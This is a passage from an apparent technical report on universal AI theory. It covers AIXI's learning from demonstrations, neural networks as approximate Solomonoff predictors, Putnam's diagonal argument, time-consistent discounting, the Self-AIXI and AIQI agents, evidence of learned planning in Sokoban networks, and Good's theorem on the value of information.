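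In Hutter's other example, the agent's first action sends it permanently either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 in every cycle, or to "hell", where it is always 0. A second environment is the same but with the two actions swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may choose hell, and nothing it learns there will get it out. Hutter concludes that no bound on lost reward can depend on the complexity of the environment alone, as Solomonoff's bound on error does. He does not count this against AIXI, because it is true of every agent that starts without the relevant knowledge.

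### Learning from a teacher

An agent that is shown the right action doesn't need a million trials to find it. But AIXI has no instruction to pay attention to demonstrations, so it would first have to learn that they are worth attention. Hutter argued in his 2003 article and his 2005 book that it would learn this quickly.

In his setup, a teacher presents pairs that satisfy some relation, such as objects and their names. Sometimes the teacher leaves out the second item and shows, say, a tree with a question mark. The agent answers in the next cycle and gets a reward of 1 if its answer fits the relation and 0 if it does not.

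The examples are part of what the agent observes, and the programs with the most weight are the shortest ones that reproduce its observations. Given enough examples, the shortest way to reproduce them is to use the relation itself, much as the shortest description of a long multiplication table is the rule for multiplying. The agent's beliefs therefore contain the relation before the agent has earned any reward. The agent still has to learn that answers that fit the relation are rewarded. The leading programs need only a short addition to express this, and its length does not depend on how complicated the relation is, so a few rewards are enough for the agent to learn it.

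Without examples, the agent would have to learn the whole relation from rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so a relation of 10,000 bits would take at least 10,000 cycles to learn. In practice it would take many more, because an ignorant agent rarely answers correctly, and another reward of 0 gives it little information. Hutter compares a chess player that is told only whether it has won with one that can study sample games.

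The 2003 version is a sketch. It assumes that the agent's own actions do not interfere with how the programs encode the examples, and Hutter expects near-optimal behaviour only if the environment meets a further condition that he does not define precisely. Still, the argument adds to the derivation a reason for learning that the convergence theorem does not provide. AIXI comes to learn from examples, without being told to, because doing so brings reward.

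### Networks trained to predict

Nobody can run the universal mixture, but one can train a neural network to imitate it. During training, the network sees many sequences, each from a different source, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its log loss. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often each occurs in training. A network that gets close to this minimum must infer from the beginning of a new sequence which kind of source produced it. It does so after training has ended, with its weights fixed, so it learns in the way the theory describes, by changing its forecasts in response to the history.

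Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with random programs as the sources. They built a small universal machine with seven instructions and let each program run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each network for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. For comparison, they also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and on data from random sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An exact Bayesian method exists for these random sources, so the researchers could measure the networks against the ideal.

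The largest transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, matched the exact method, and their forecasts on individual sequences were nearly identical. The largest LSTM, an older kind of network, came close. The ideal forecasts for the random programs are incomputable, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used the length of each generating program to calculate an upper bound on the ideal's loss. Every network's loss was below this bound, but they call the bound loose, and the ideal's loss may also be far below it. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory would suggest. Transformers trained on the random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, which they had never seen.

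The networks did worse on longer sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, and the transformers failed while the LSTMs held up better. The exact Bayesian method works at any length. A transformer can evidently match the Bayesian forecasts at the lengths it was trained on without having learned the general rule behind them.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, extend this interpretation to large language models. A forecaster that assigns probability $p$ to the next symbol can be used to store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Training on vast and varied text would then approximate universal compression, and hence Solomonoff's method. The paper's evidence includes Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, which compressed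 images to 48.0 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 61.7 and 30.3 per cent respectively.

These figures leave out the size of the model. If its 70 billion parameters are counted, the compressed gigabyte is about 140 times as large as the original. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained models on 165 gigabytes of text, images and sound, looking for ones small enough to compress competitively even when their parameters are counted. They found some, but these models transferred only weakly to kinds of data missing from their training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that fitting data while keeping a network's weights small is an optimal form of compression in the limit of ever more complex tasks, provided that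 training finds the best solution. But that procedure settles on one short program rather than averaging over all programs, as Solomonoff's does.

There is also direct evidence against the Bayesian reading. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. Genewein and colleagues report that language models systematically violate this condition. They explain that the theory describes only a perfectly trained network, and real networks are not perfectly trained. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute by studying real networks.

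Another difference is that a network trained to predict records of other people's behaviour treats its own actions as more data of the same kind. Suppose the records show experts who know which of two doors is safe and always take it. If the network picks the left door at random, it then treats that choice as evidence that the left door is safe. AIXI cannot make this mistake, because its environments take actions as input. Genewein and colleagues think that to avoid it, networks must be trained by acting and observing the consequences.

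According to Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, an imperfect copy of the mixture can predict almost as well as the mixture on average but much worse on some individual sources. If the copy's expected log loss over the whole run is a thousandth of a bit above the mixture's, its additional squared error, averaged over all sources according to the prior, is less than a thousandth. In a single source of complexity $K$, however, the additional error can be of the order of $2^K$ times the gap in log loss. For some sources with a complexity of 30 bits, that could mean about a million, while the exact mixture's total error is at most about 10.

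Li and Teng's construction takes an opening to which the mixture assigns almost no probability and makes the copy's forecasts worse only after that opening. The average score hardly changes because the opening is so rare. But when a source always begins with that opening, the copy gives all of the worsened forecasts. A predictor can therefore score well on average across a broad set of tests and still learn very poorly in a rare environment.

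### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He directed it at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction, but it applies to any learning machine. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor. But the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

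Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument because it is not computable, but Sterkenburg finds that this escape fails. Defenders can say that the predictor is nearly computable, since a computer's estimates of the universal prior only ever rise towards the correct value. They can add that the class of priors a computer can approach in this way contains a universal member, while the class of computable priors does not. But a forecast is a ratio of two values of the prior, and a ratio of two rising estimates can go up or down. To use such a predictor, one has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

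The same holds for Li and Teng's guarantee. They prove that if a copy's gap from the universal mixture is finite over an unlimited run, its total error stays finite in every environment. Every computable copy has infinite error on the sequence built against it, so none can satisfy the condition. Their bounds can help a real predictor only over runs of limited length.

A common reply is that an unreachable ideal can still guide practice, but Sterkenburg doubts that this one gives much guidance. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on length and time that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff's method rules out almost nothing. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run.

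A better reply is that the source of a sequence like Putnam's has to run the predictor at every step and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The source therefore needs at least as much computing power as the predictor, and a motive for defeating it. Weather and planets don't behave this way, but a market might if rivals have copied one's forecasting software. This makes the failure less alarming in practice, but Putnam's conclusion stands. AIXI can learn any computable regularity, but nothing that anyone can build can do so. Real learners succeed by making narrower assumptions about their world, which the theory does not supply.

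### Updating beliefs and forming concepts

Since AIXI's set of hypotheses is complete from the start, learning only moves weight from some hypotheses to others. This seems to leave out an important part of what people mean by learning, which is forming new ideas. Chemists had no concept of oxygen before they arrived at it, so they were not raising their confidence in an idea they had always held at low probability.

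Rathmanner and Hutter would answer that concepts matter only through the predictions they lead to. They maintain that any concept-learning problem can be restated as sequence prediction, and that in practice the models behind good predictions don't matter in themselves. On this view, the mixture always included a program that uses the concept of oxygen, with a tiny weight, and the discovery of oxygen is the growth of that weight until the program dominates the predictions. The argument about the teacher supports them up to a point. In it, the agent learns a relation from examples and then easily reuses it to answer questions and earn reward, so an observer would say that it had acquired a concept.

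Prediction can also produce concepts. Genewein and colleagues cite a network that was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, to predict the next move. It developed an internal representation of the board, although the lists contained no description of one.

But this example also supports the objection. The network formed its picture of the board during training, as its internal weights changed. The Bayesian account applies to the finished network, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it makes no predictions about the course of training. After training, the network is limited to the hypotheses it has absorbed, and in theory no input can make it settle on a task to which its training gave no weight. For a real learner, adding a hypothesis to the set is thus a different process from changing the weights on hypotheses already in it, and often a harder one. AIXI never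 faces this problem, because its definition includes all the hypotheses from the start, along with the unlimited computation needed to consult them. For the same reason, it can never learn anything just by thinking, without new data.

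## Planning as looking ahead through possible futures

Thinking cannot improve AIXI's beliefs without new data, but it determines how AIXI acts on them. AIXI plans by applying expectimax to the mixture $\xi$. It works through the environment's possible responses and its own best replies to them, up to the horizon. Each imagined response is added to an imagined history, and the weights on the environments shift just as they would if the response were real, which changes the agent's forecasts for later steps. A plan can therefore allow for events that would change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

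Suppose the agent must go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.4 now and 0.4 in the next cycle. Going right gives no reward now and a reward of 1 in the next cycle. Neither choice gives any reward after that.

| How the future counts | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle only | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two cycles, equally | 0.8 | 1 | Right |
| Discounting with $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | Left |
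| Discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.76 | 0.9 | Right |

With discounting, the agent switches from left to right at $\gamma = 2/3$. Uncertainty about the environment changes this threshold. If the agent assigns only 0.7 probability to environments where going right is rewarded, and going right yields no reward in the others, then right has an expected value of 0.7 over two cycles and left is again the better choice.

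The instruction to maximise expected reward does not determine which row of the table to use. An AIXI with a one-cycle horizon has the same universal prior and learns from its history equally well, but its formula has only one maximum and one average, and it does no planning. Planning therefore follows from reward maximisation only once someone has chosen a horizon of at least two cycles, and a longer horizon produces more planning.

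### When plans stay consistent

The choice of discounting also settles whether the agent will carry out its own plans. Kim and Lee give the standard form of a *time-consistent* discount. It attaches a fixed weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$ to each cycle $k$, with a finite total, and the agent in cycle $t$ maximises

$$R_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\,r_k, \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

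Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ rescales all future rewards by the same factor, so the weight of cycle 101 relative to cycle 100 is the same whether the agent is planning in cycle 1 or in cycle 99. The passing of time alone therefore gives it no reason to revise its plan. Ordinary discounting fits this form, with $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, and so does a fixed lifetime, in which every cycle up to the last has weight 1.

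If the weight depends on distance in some other way, the agent can abandon its own plan. Suppose a reward $j$ cycles ahead counts for $1/(1+j)$, and the choice between left and right lies ten cycles in the future. Left is then worth $0.4/11 + 0.4/12$, about 0.070, and right is worth $1/12$, about 0.083, so the agent plans to go right. When the moment comes, left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, so it goes left, even though it has learned nothing in the meantime.

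A window that moves along with the agent can be worse. Suppose an agent can take a prize only once, and the prize is worth $k/(k+1)$ in cycle $k$. An agent that always looks exactly two cycles ahead sees that the prize will be worth slightly more in the next cycle, so it plans to take it then. It reasons the same way in every cycle, so it never takes the prize. With ordinary discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent plans from the start to take the prize in cycle 3, and does.

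Hutter's idea of a horizon that grows with age need not cause such reversals. With $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, an agent of age $t$ gives about half of its total weight to the next $t$ cycles. Given the choice between left and right, it goes left in cycles 1 to 4 and right from cycle 5 onward. It grows more patient, but it still follows a plan it could have made in cycle 1. However, some guarantees are lost. Kim and Lee can extend their results about an agent described below only to discounts that fall at least as fast as a geometric sequence, which excludes $1/k^2$.

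### Is the look-ahead an assumption?

This report earlier listed planning among the traits written into AIXI's definition, because the formula alternates between maxima and averages. But Kim and Lee define AIXI as the policy with the highest value in the mixture. Their definition does not involve search, so expectimax is only a method for finding that policy. The behaviour is the same under both definitions, and it is far-sighted because the value includes later rewards, with the horizon setting how far ahead they count.

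We don't yet know whether an agent has to search through possible futures to act with foresight. One way to find out is to build an agent that doesn't search and see how it behaves. Researchers have done this twice, on paper and in small experiments.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) draws on game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search ahead during training and train a network to predict which moves the search will pick, so that later decisions need less searching. AIXI is less efficient because it repeats the entire search after every observation. The paper's alternative, Self-AIXI, works in four steps.

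1. It keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments.
2. It keeps another mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. This one forecasts the agent's own next action, and Bayes's rule updates it on the actions the agent takes.
3. For each available action $a$, it calculates $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$, the reward to expect if it takes $a$ now and from then on behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.
4. It takes the action with the highest result. That action joins the history and becomes evidence for $\zeta$.

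Self-AIXI still averages over possible futures to calculate the third step, but the formula maximises only over the present action, not over later ones. Its present choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted of itself, because a maximum is never below an average. It then comes to predict the improved behaviour and improves on that.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the best value in the mixture and Self-AIXI's value shrinks to zero, whichever environment in the class is the true one. In the long run, Self-AIXI therefore does as well as AIXI, judged by AIXI's own beliefs. The proof starts from the agent's forecasts of its own actions. If Self-AIXI's policy is among those in $\zeta$, these forecasts converge to what it does, for the same reason that Solomonoff's forecasts converge to the true source. Once they have converged, the agent can gain almost nothing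 by changing a single action.

An agent is optimal, by Bellman's equation, if there is no situation in which it could gain by changing a single action. But Self-AIXI's forecasts of itself converge only along the history it experiences. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This assumption concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the difference between the best possible value and the agent's own value. It limits how much larger the shortfall may be after the worst possible next action than after the action the agent takes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall may be only about one per cent larger, on average. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases.

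Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". His counterexample is an agent on an island that would like to reach the next one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI jumps in because its formula assumes that it will also pick the best action later. Self-AIXI has to rely on a prediction of its own actions. If staying is worth 0.8, reaching the next island 1 and drowning 0, and Self-AIXI predicts a 0.7 chance that it will swim, then jumping is worth 0.7 and it stays on the beach. It would have swum, but it gets no evidence of that by staying.

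The objection is right about the theorem, since nothing in Self-AIXI's definition excludes this case. Kim and Lee repair the proof by making the agent act at random with a small probability $\tau$ in each cycle. Every short sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring, so the agent can observe how it behaves after actions it would not have chosen. They prove, without assuming that the agent is sensible, that it eventually stays within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The margin depends on $\tau$ and never reaches zero, because the random actions never stop. These actions will also sometimes do harm, such as causing a swimmer to sink.

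Both versions still require the agent's own policy to be one of the hypotheses in $\zeta$. This is hard to arrange, because the policy depends on $\zeta$ and is harder to compute than the policies $\zeta$ would ordinarily contain. Catt and colleagues assume it without giving an example. The known solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses one to construct universal agents that include themselves among their hypotheses. The construction is mathematically sound, but it takes self-prediction even further from being computable.

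Still, an agent that predicts its own actions has an advantage over AIXI. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it treats every future action as its own to choose. An agent that forecasts its actions from experience can learn that it does not control itself there. The maxima in AIXI's formula rest on the factual assumption that the agent will carry out whatever it decides, so planning by expectimax can go wrong when that assumption is false.

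The experiments with Self-AIXI say little about doing without search. Catt and colleagues compared two programs on five small tasks, and both used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of going through all of them. The programs differed in how they filled in later actions during the search: one picked them at random and the other used a learned model of itself. Self-prediction clearly won on three tasks, such as a small maze where it averaged 1.08 points per step against −1.0, and made no real difference on the other two. Each result comes from a single run of 10,000 steps. (Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, read Self-AIXI as an agent that seeks control over its surroundings, but their reading rests on a term that Catt and colleagues' definition does not contain.)

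### An agent that predicts only its returns

Self-AIXI still has a model of its environment. Most reinforcement learning in practice is *model-free*, meaning that the agent has no component that predicts what the environment will do next. It learns directly which actions lead to reward. Whether such an agent could be universally optimal was an open problem until Kim and Lee constructed one, which they call AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". ("Q" is the usual symbol for the value of an action.)

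AIQI treats its own success as a sequence to predict. It looks back at an action it took some time ago and adds up the discounted rewards of the $H$ cycles that began with it. This sum is the action's *return*, which AIQI rounds down to one of $M$ levels. A Bayesian mixture then forecasts the return of each action available now, given the history and the returns of past actions. Instead of environments, the hypotheses in this mixture are *return-predictors*, rules that give a probability to each level of return. Write $\psi(z \mid h_{<t}\,a)$ for the mixture's probability that action $a$ will bring return $z$. The estimated value of the action is

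$$\hat{Q}(h_{<t},a) = \sum_{z} z\;\psi(z \mid h_{<t}\,a),$$

and AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

The return of the last action is not yet known, because most of its rewards are still to come. Kim and Lee therefore write returns into the history only at every $N$th cycle, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and keep $N$ separate mixtures, one for each position in the $N$-cycle period. In every cycle, one of the mixtures has all the returns it needs.

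In the choice between left and right, with a two-cycle return and no discounting, AIQI would eventually learn from its record that going left brings a return of 0.8 and going right brings 1, so it would go right. To make this choice, it would need to predict only the return, not the events that follow a right turn.

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. They also prove that AIQI comes within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimality, AIXI's defining property. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their conditions require returns that cover 917 cycles, at least 10,000 levels, and a random action no more than once in 10,000 cycles on average. The one substantial assumption, similar to Self-AIXI's, is that the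 hypotheses include the true return-predictor, even though it depends on AIQI's own behaviour. A reflective oracle again makes this possible. The theorem does not establish how long AIQI takes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value and stay there.

So given a horizon and enough experience, an agent that only predicts its returns, without looking ahead through possible futures, acts almost as well as a perfect planner.

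AIQI does not learn to act optimally in every situation where a planner would, as Kim and Lee show with another theorem. Suppose AIQI learns from a record of another player's behaviour in short episodes. Starting with any action other than action 1 earns 0.2 at the end of the episode. Starting with action 1 earns 1 if the player repeats it until the episode ends, and otherwise nothing. The recorded player often starts with action 1 but repeats it to the end only one time in ten. Starting with action 1 has therefore earned 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 from other openings, so AIQI concludes that it is the worse opening. An agent that knew the rules and looked ahead would see that it could earn 1 by repeating action 1. AIXI learns to act optimally from such a record if any policy can.

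This example distinguishes the two kinds of agent more clearly than any long-run result does. An agent that looks ahead can combine things it knows into a course of action that nobody has tried, or that has mostly failed when others tried it. An agent that predicts returns reaches the same result only after it has acted for itself and its random actions have corrected it.

Kim and Lee also compared computable versions of AIQI and AIXI on three small games, including a simplified poker. AIQI earned more for the same computing time. But it decides much faster, so it had ten times as many steps to learn from. The comparison therefore shows that AIQI takes less computing time per decision, but not that it makes better use of experience.

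### What the behaviour of a general agent reveals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. AIQI appears to confirm this view, but a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counts against it.

Their agent receives a goal as input and acts to achieve it. Goals can be chains of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or else alerting an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can observe which action the agent picks for each goal can work out the probability $P$ that a given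 action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, goals of depth 51 give an error of at most 0.1. Lowering that limit to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. To find out how often a push opens a jammed door, one could offer the agent two options, each requiring fifty pushes. It succeeds under the first if the door opens at most twenty times, and under the second if the door opens more often than that. If the two options begin with different actions, a competent agent's first action shows which outcome is more likely. One can narrow down the probability by repeating the question with other numbers in place of twenty, without looking inside the agent.

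The theorem's conditions are strict: the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state in full, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the condition that the agent sees everything, and also covers agents that randomise and agents that are less general. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate given by the formula.

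The horizon also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. An agent needs to know how its world works only when it has to get several steps right in a row.

The theorem is compatible with AIQI, which has no model of its environment, for two reasons. First, the theorem concerns agents that can take on many goals, while AIQI pursues one fixed reward. If the environment announced a new goal from time to time and rewarded success, and AIQI became good at all of them, the theorem would apply to it as well. One could then extract the transition probabilities from its choices, although no part of it was built to hold them. Second, "world model" has several meanings, ranging from predictors of the next state to generators of video, as *An Introduction to World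 Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. The theorem establishes only that the information about transitions is present in the policy.

That is less than planning, since Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists, not that the agent uses it. If the giant table from the discussion of Block's machine listed the right action for every state and every goal, it would satisfy the theorem, and one could extract the transition probabilities from it, but it would never consider a possible future. Finding out whether a real agent considers possible futures requires examining its inner workings.

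### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it using only reward. The network's layers have memory and run several rounds of computation before each move, but it has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. It still behaved like a planner. It did better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and its successors outperform MuZero, which has both a model and a search procedure.

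Such behaviour could also come from a large stock of habits, like never pushing a box into a corner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish planning from habit. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained a network of Guez's type on 250 million moves, in levels with an 8-by-8 grid and four boxes, and looked inside it for each of these three processes.

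To look for plans inside the network, the researchers trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game and from which side, or whether a box would leave it and in which direction. These probes predicted far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, so the network held information about moves it had not yet made.

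The routes also formed step by step, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation, its routes matched its later actions more closely. A stored habit would not need the extra computation. Their evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of individual games in which a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one.

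To test whether the plans affect the player's moves, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same end, then altered the network's activity so that it would represent the long one. If the plan had no effect on the moves, the player would still have taken the short route.

| Change made to the plan | Took the long route | With random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
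| Route of the player | 90 to 99 per cent | 28 to 34 per cent |
| Route of a box | 56 to 81 per cent | 4 to 32 per cent |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The results for random changes vary widely between trials, but the difference is large in every layer. Bush and colleagues also followed the network through the first 50 million moves of training. The plans became readable at about the stage when extra time began to help.

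Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later filled in much of what was missing about evaluation by partly reverse-engineering a network of this kind in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found groups of units that store future moves, and connections between them that encode how each action changes a position on the board. These connections are part of a world model, which the network learned without being explicitly trained to. The connections extend a route square by square from both ends. At an obstacle, the units take negative values, and the same connections carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Programmers call this backtracking.

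In this case, reward was therefore enough to produce a search through possible futures in a network that started without one. It is uncertain how far this result generalises. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a miniature Pac-Man game and in a network of another design, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is a favourable setting for learning to plan, because a short-sighted move can make a puzzle unsolvable and because the layers of Guez's network are grids with one cell for every square of the board.

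## Curiosity as a means to reward

Learning and planning together give an agent a reason to be curious. An agent that plans as AIXI does foresees how each possible observation would change its beliefs, and how it would then act. An action that reveals something useful therefore has a higher expected reward than if it revealed nothing. *Instrumental curiosity* means seeking information because it will probably bring reward later. Someone who reads about a city before moving there may be curious in this way. Intrinsic curiosity needs no later reward, as when someone reads about extinct languages for pleasure. The only reward in AIXI's formula comes from the environment, so any curiosity that follows from the formula must be instrumental.

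Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives the example of a bet that gains a dollar if the racehorse Red Rum wins and loses a dollar otherwise. A bettor who gives the horse a 0.4 chance of winning should decline, because the bet loses 20 cents on average. But a tipster is about to make a forecast. The bettor thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the tipster will predict a win, and that the horse wins 70 per cent of the time after that forecast and 20 per cent of the time after a forecast of a loss. If the tipster predicts a win, the bet gains 40 cents on average; otherwise the bettor declines and loses nothing. Listening first is therefore worth 0.4 × 40, or 16 cents. This gain in expected reward from learning something before a choice is called the *value of information*.

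A bettor who planned with fixed beliefs would see no point in the tip, since the bet would look as bad after it as before. AIXI avoids this mistake because its look-ahead includes how the tip would change its beliefs, so it plans to bet only if the tipster predicts a win.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected reward. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson's 1931 article *Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?* contains an early form of the argument, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024).

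Let $P(e)$ be the probability that looking will produce the observation $e$, and let $\mathbb{E}[r \mid a, e]$ be the expected reward of action $a$ given that observation. Good's theorem is then

$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid a,e\,]\;\ge\;\max_{a}\,\sum_{e} P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid a,e\,].$$

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the action that is best without looking is still available after every observation, so the best action after each observation is at least as good. Averaging over the observations preserves the inequality.

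Ahmed and Salow compare looking before deciding to letting each US state choose the tax regime that suits it best from a national list. The total result can't be worse than under any single national regime, because every state could have chosen that regime.

The two sides are equal if the same action remains best whatever the agent observes. If the tip could only move the bettor's estimate of Red Rum's chances to 0.3 or 0.45, the bettor would decline either way, and the tip would be worth nothing even though it changed the bettor's beliefs. Instrumental curiosity therefore extends only to information that might change what the agent does.

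Good's inequality also explains why AIXI needs no separate term for the value of information. The alternating sums and maxima in its formula correspond to the left side of the inequality. If all the maxima came first, the formula would resemble the right side, and information would have no value to the agent.

### Whether AIXI meets the theorem's conditions

The proof of Good's theorem assumes that getting information doesn't change the reward each action would bring, and the theorem can fail when it does. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Learning who the villain is before choosing would take no effort, but it would spoil the novel.

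Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. The evidence therefore favours "even" whenever the truth is odd, and "odd" whenever it is even. If a bet on either parity costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when right, a person who looks first will buy the losing bet. This is possible only because the person doesn't know exactly what evidence the glance has provided. Someone who knew the evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of inexact perception, but reply that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on the outcome of that dispute.

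AIXI can't be in this position. Its observations are symbols from a fixed list, and it records each one exactly in its history. If a robot's camera gives a blurred image of a clock, the robot still has an exact record of that image and can reason about what would have produced it.

Another of Schwarz's cases involves a reliable predictor. If she expected you to look out of the window, she put $1 in a black box. If not, she put $2 in a white one. You give each possibility a probability of 0.5, so without looking you take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. Looking convinces you that she expected it, so you switch to the black box, whose expected payoff was only 50 cents before you looked. AIXI doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the world, so looking would leave its beliefs about the boxes unchanged. It would still take the white box, which a reliable predictor would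 have left empty. Good's theorem still holds here, because it concerns only the reward an agent expects, which can differ from the reward it gets.

The proof also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "between 0.3 and 0.6", under the existing decision theories for such beliefs. The proof further assumes that the agent will later choose by its present standards. An agent whose way of discounting leads it to abandon its own plans may have good reason to avoid information.

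An AIXI with a time-consistent discount meets all the conditions that concern the agent. The remaining conditions concern the world, and they often do not hold. Investigating can disturb the world, and it usually takes a cycle that the agent could have used to obtain reward. AIXI's look-ahead accounts for these drawbacks, so AIXI investigates only when the expected benefit outweighs them.

### An agent that tries and then gives up

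Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small example in which this comparison first favours exploring and later rules it out. An agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 0.5. The risky one pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on, or else it never pays at all. The agent's prior gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and gives each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ a probability of

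$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)},$$

which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. These fractions add up to the other half. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 in every step is worth 1.

One success is enough, because the risky action never stops paying once it has started. If the agent tries it at step 0 and returns to the safe action after a failure, the expected value is

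$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\,(0.1\cdot 0+0.9\cdot 0.5)=0.5875.$$

The agent should experiment, because playing safe forever has a value of only 0.5. Trying the risky action has an immediate expected reward of 0.25, half that of the safe action, so it is worthwhile only because the agent can use the result in every later step. Waiting a little is even better. The probability that the risky action has started to give reward is 3/8 by step 2, and a plan to try it once at that point has a value of about 0.627 at the outset.

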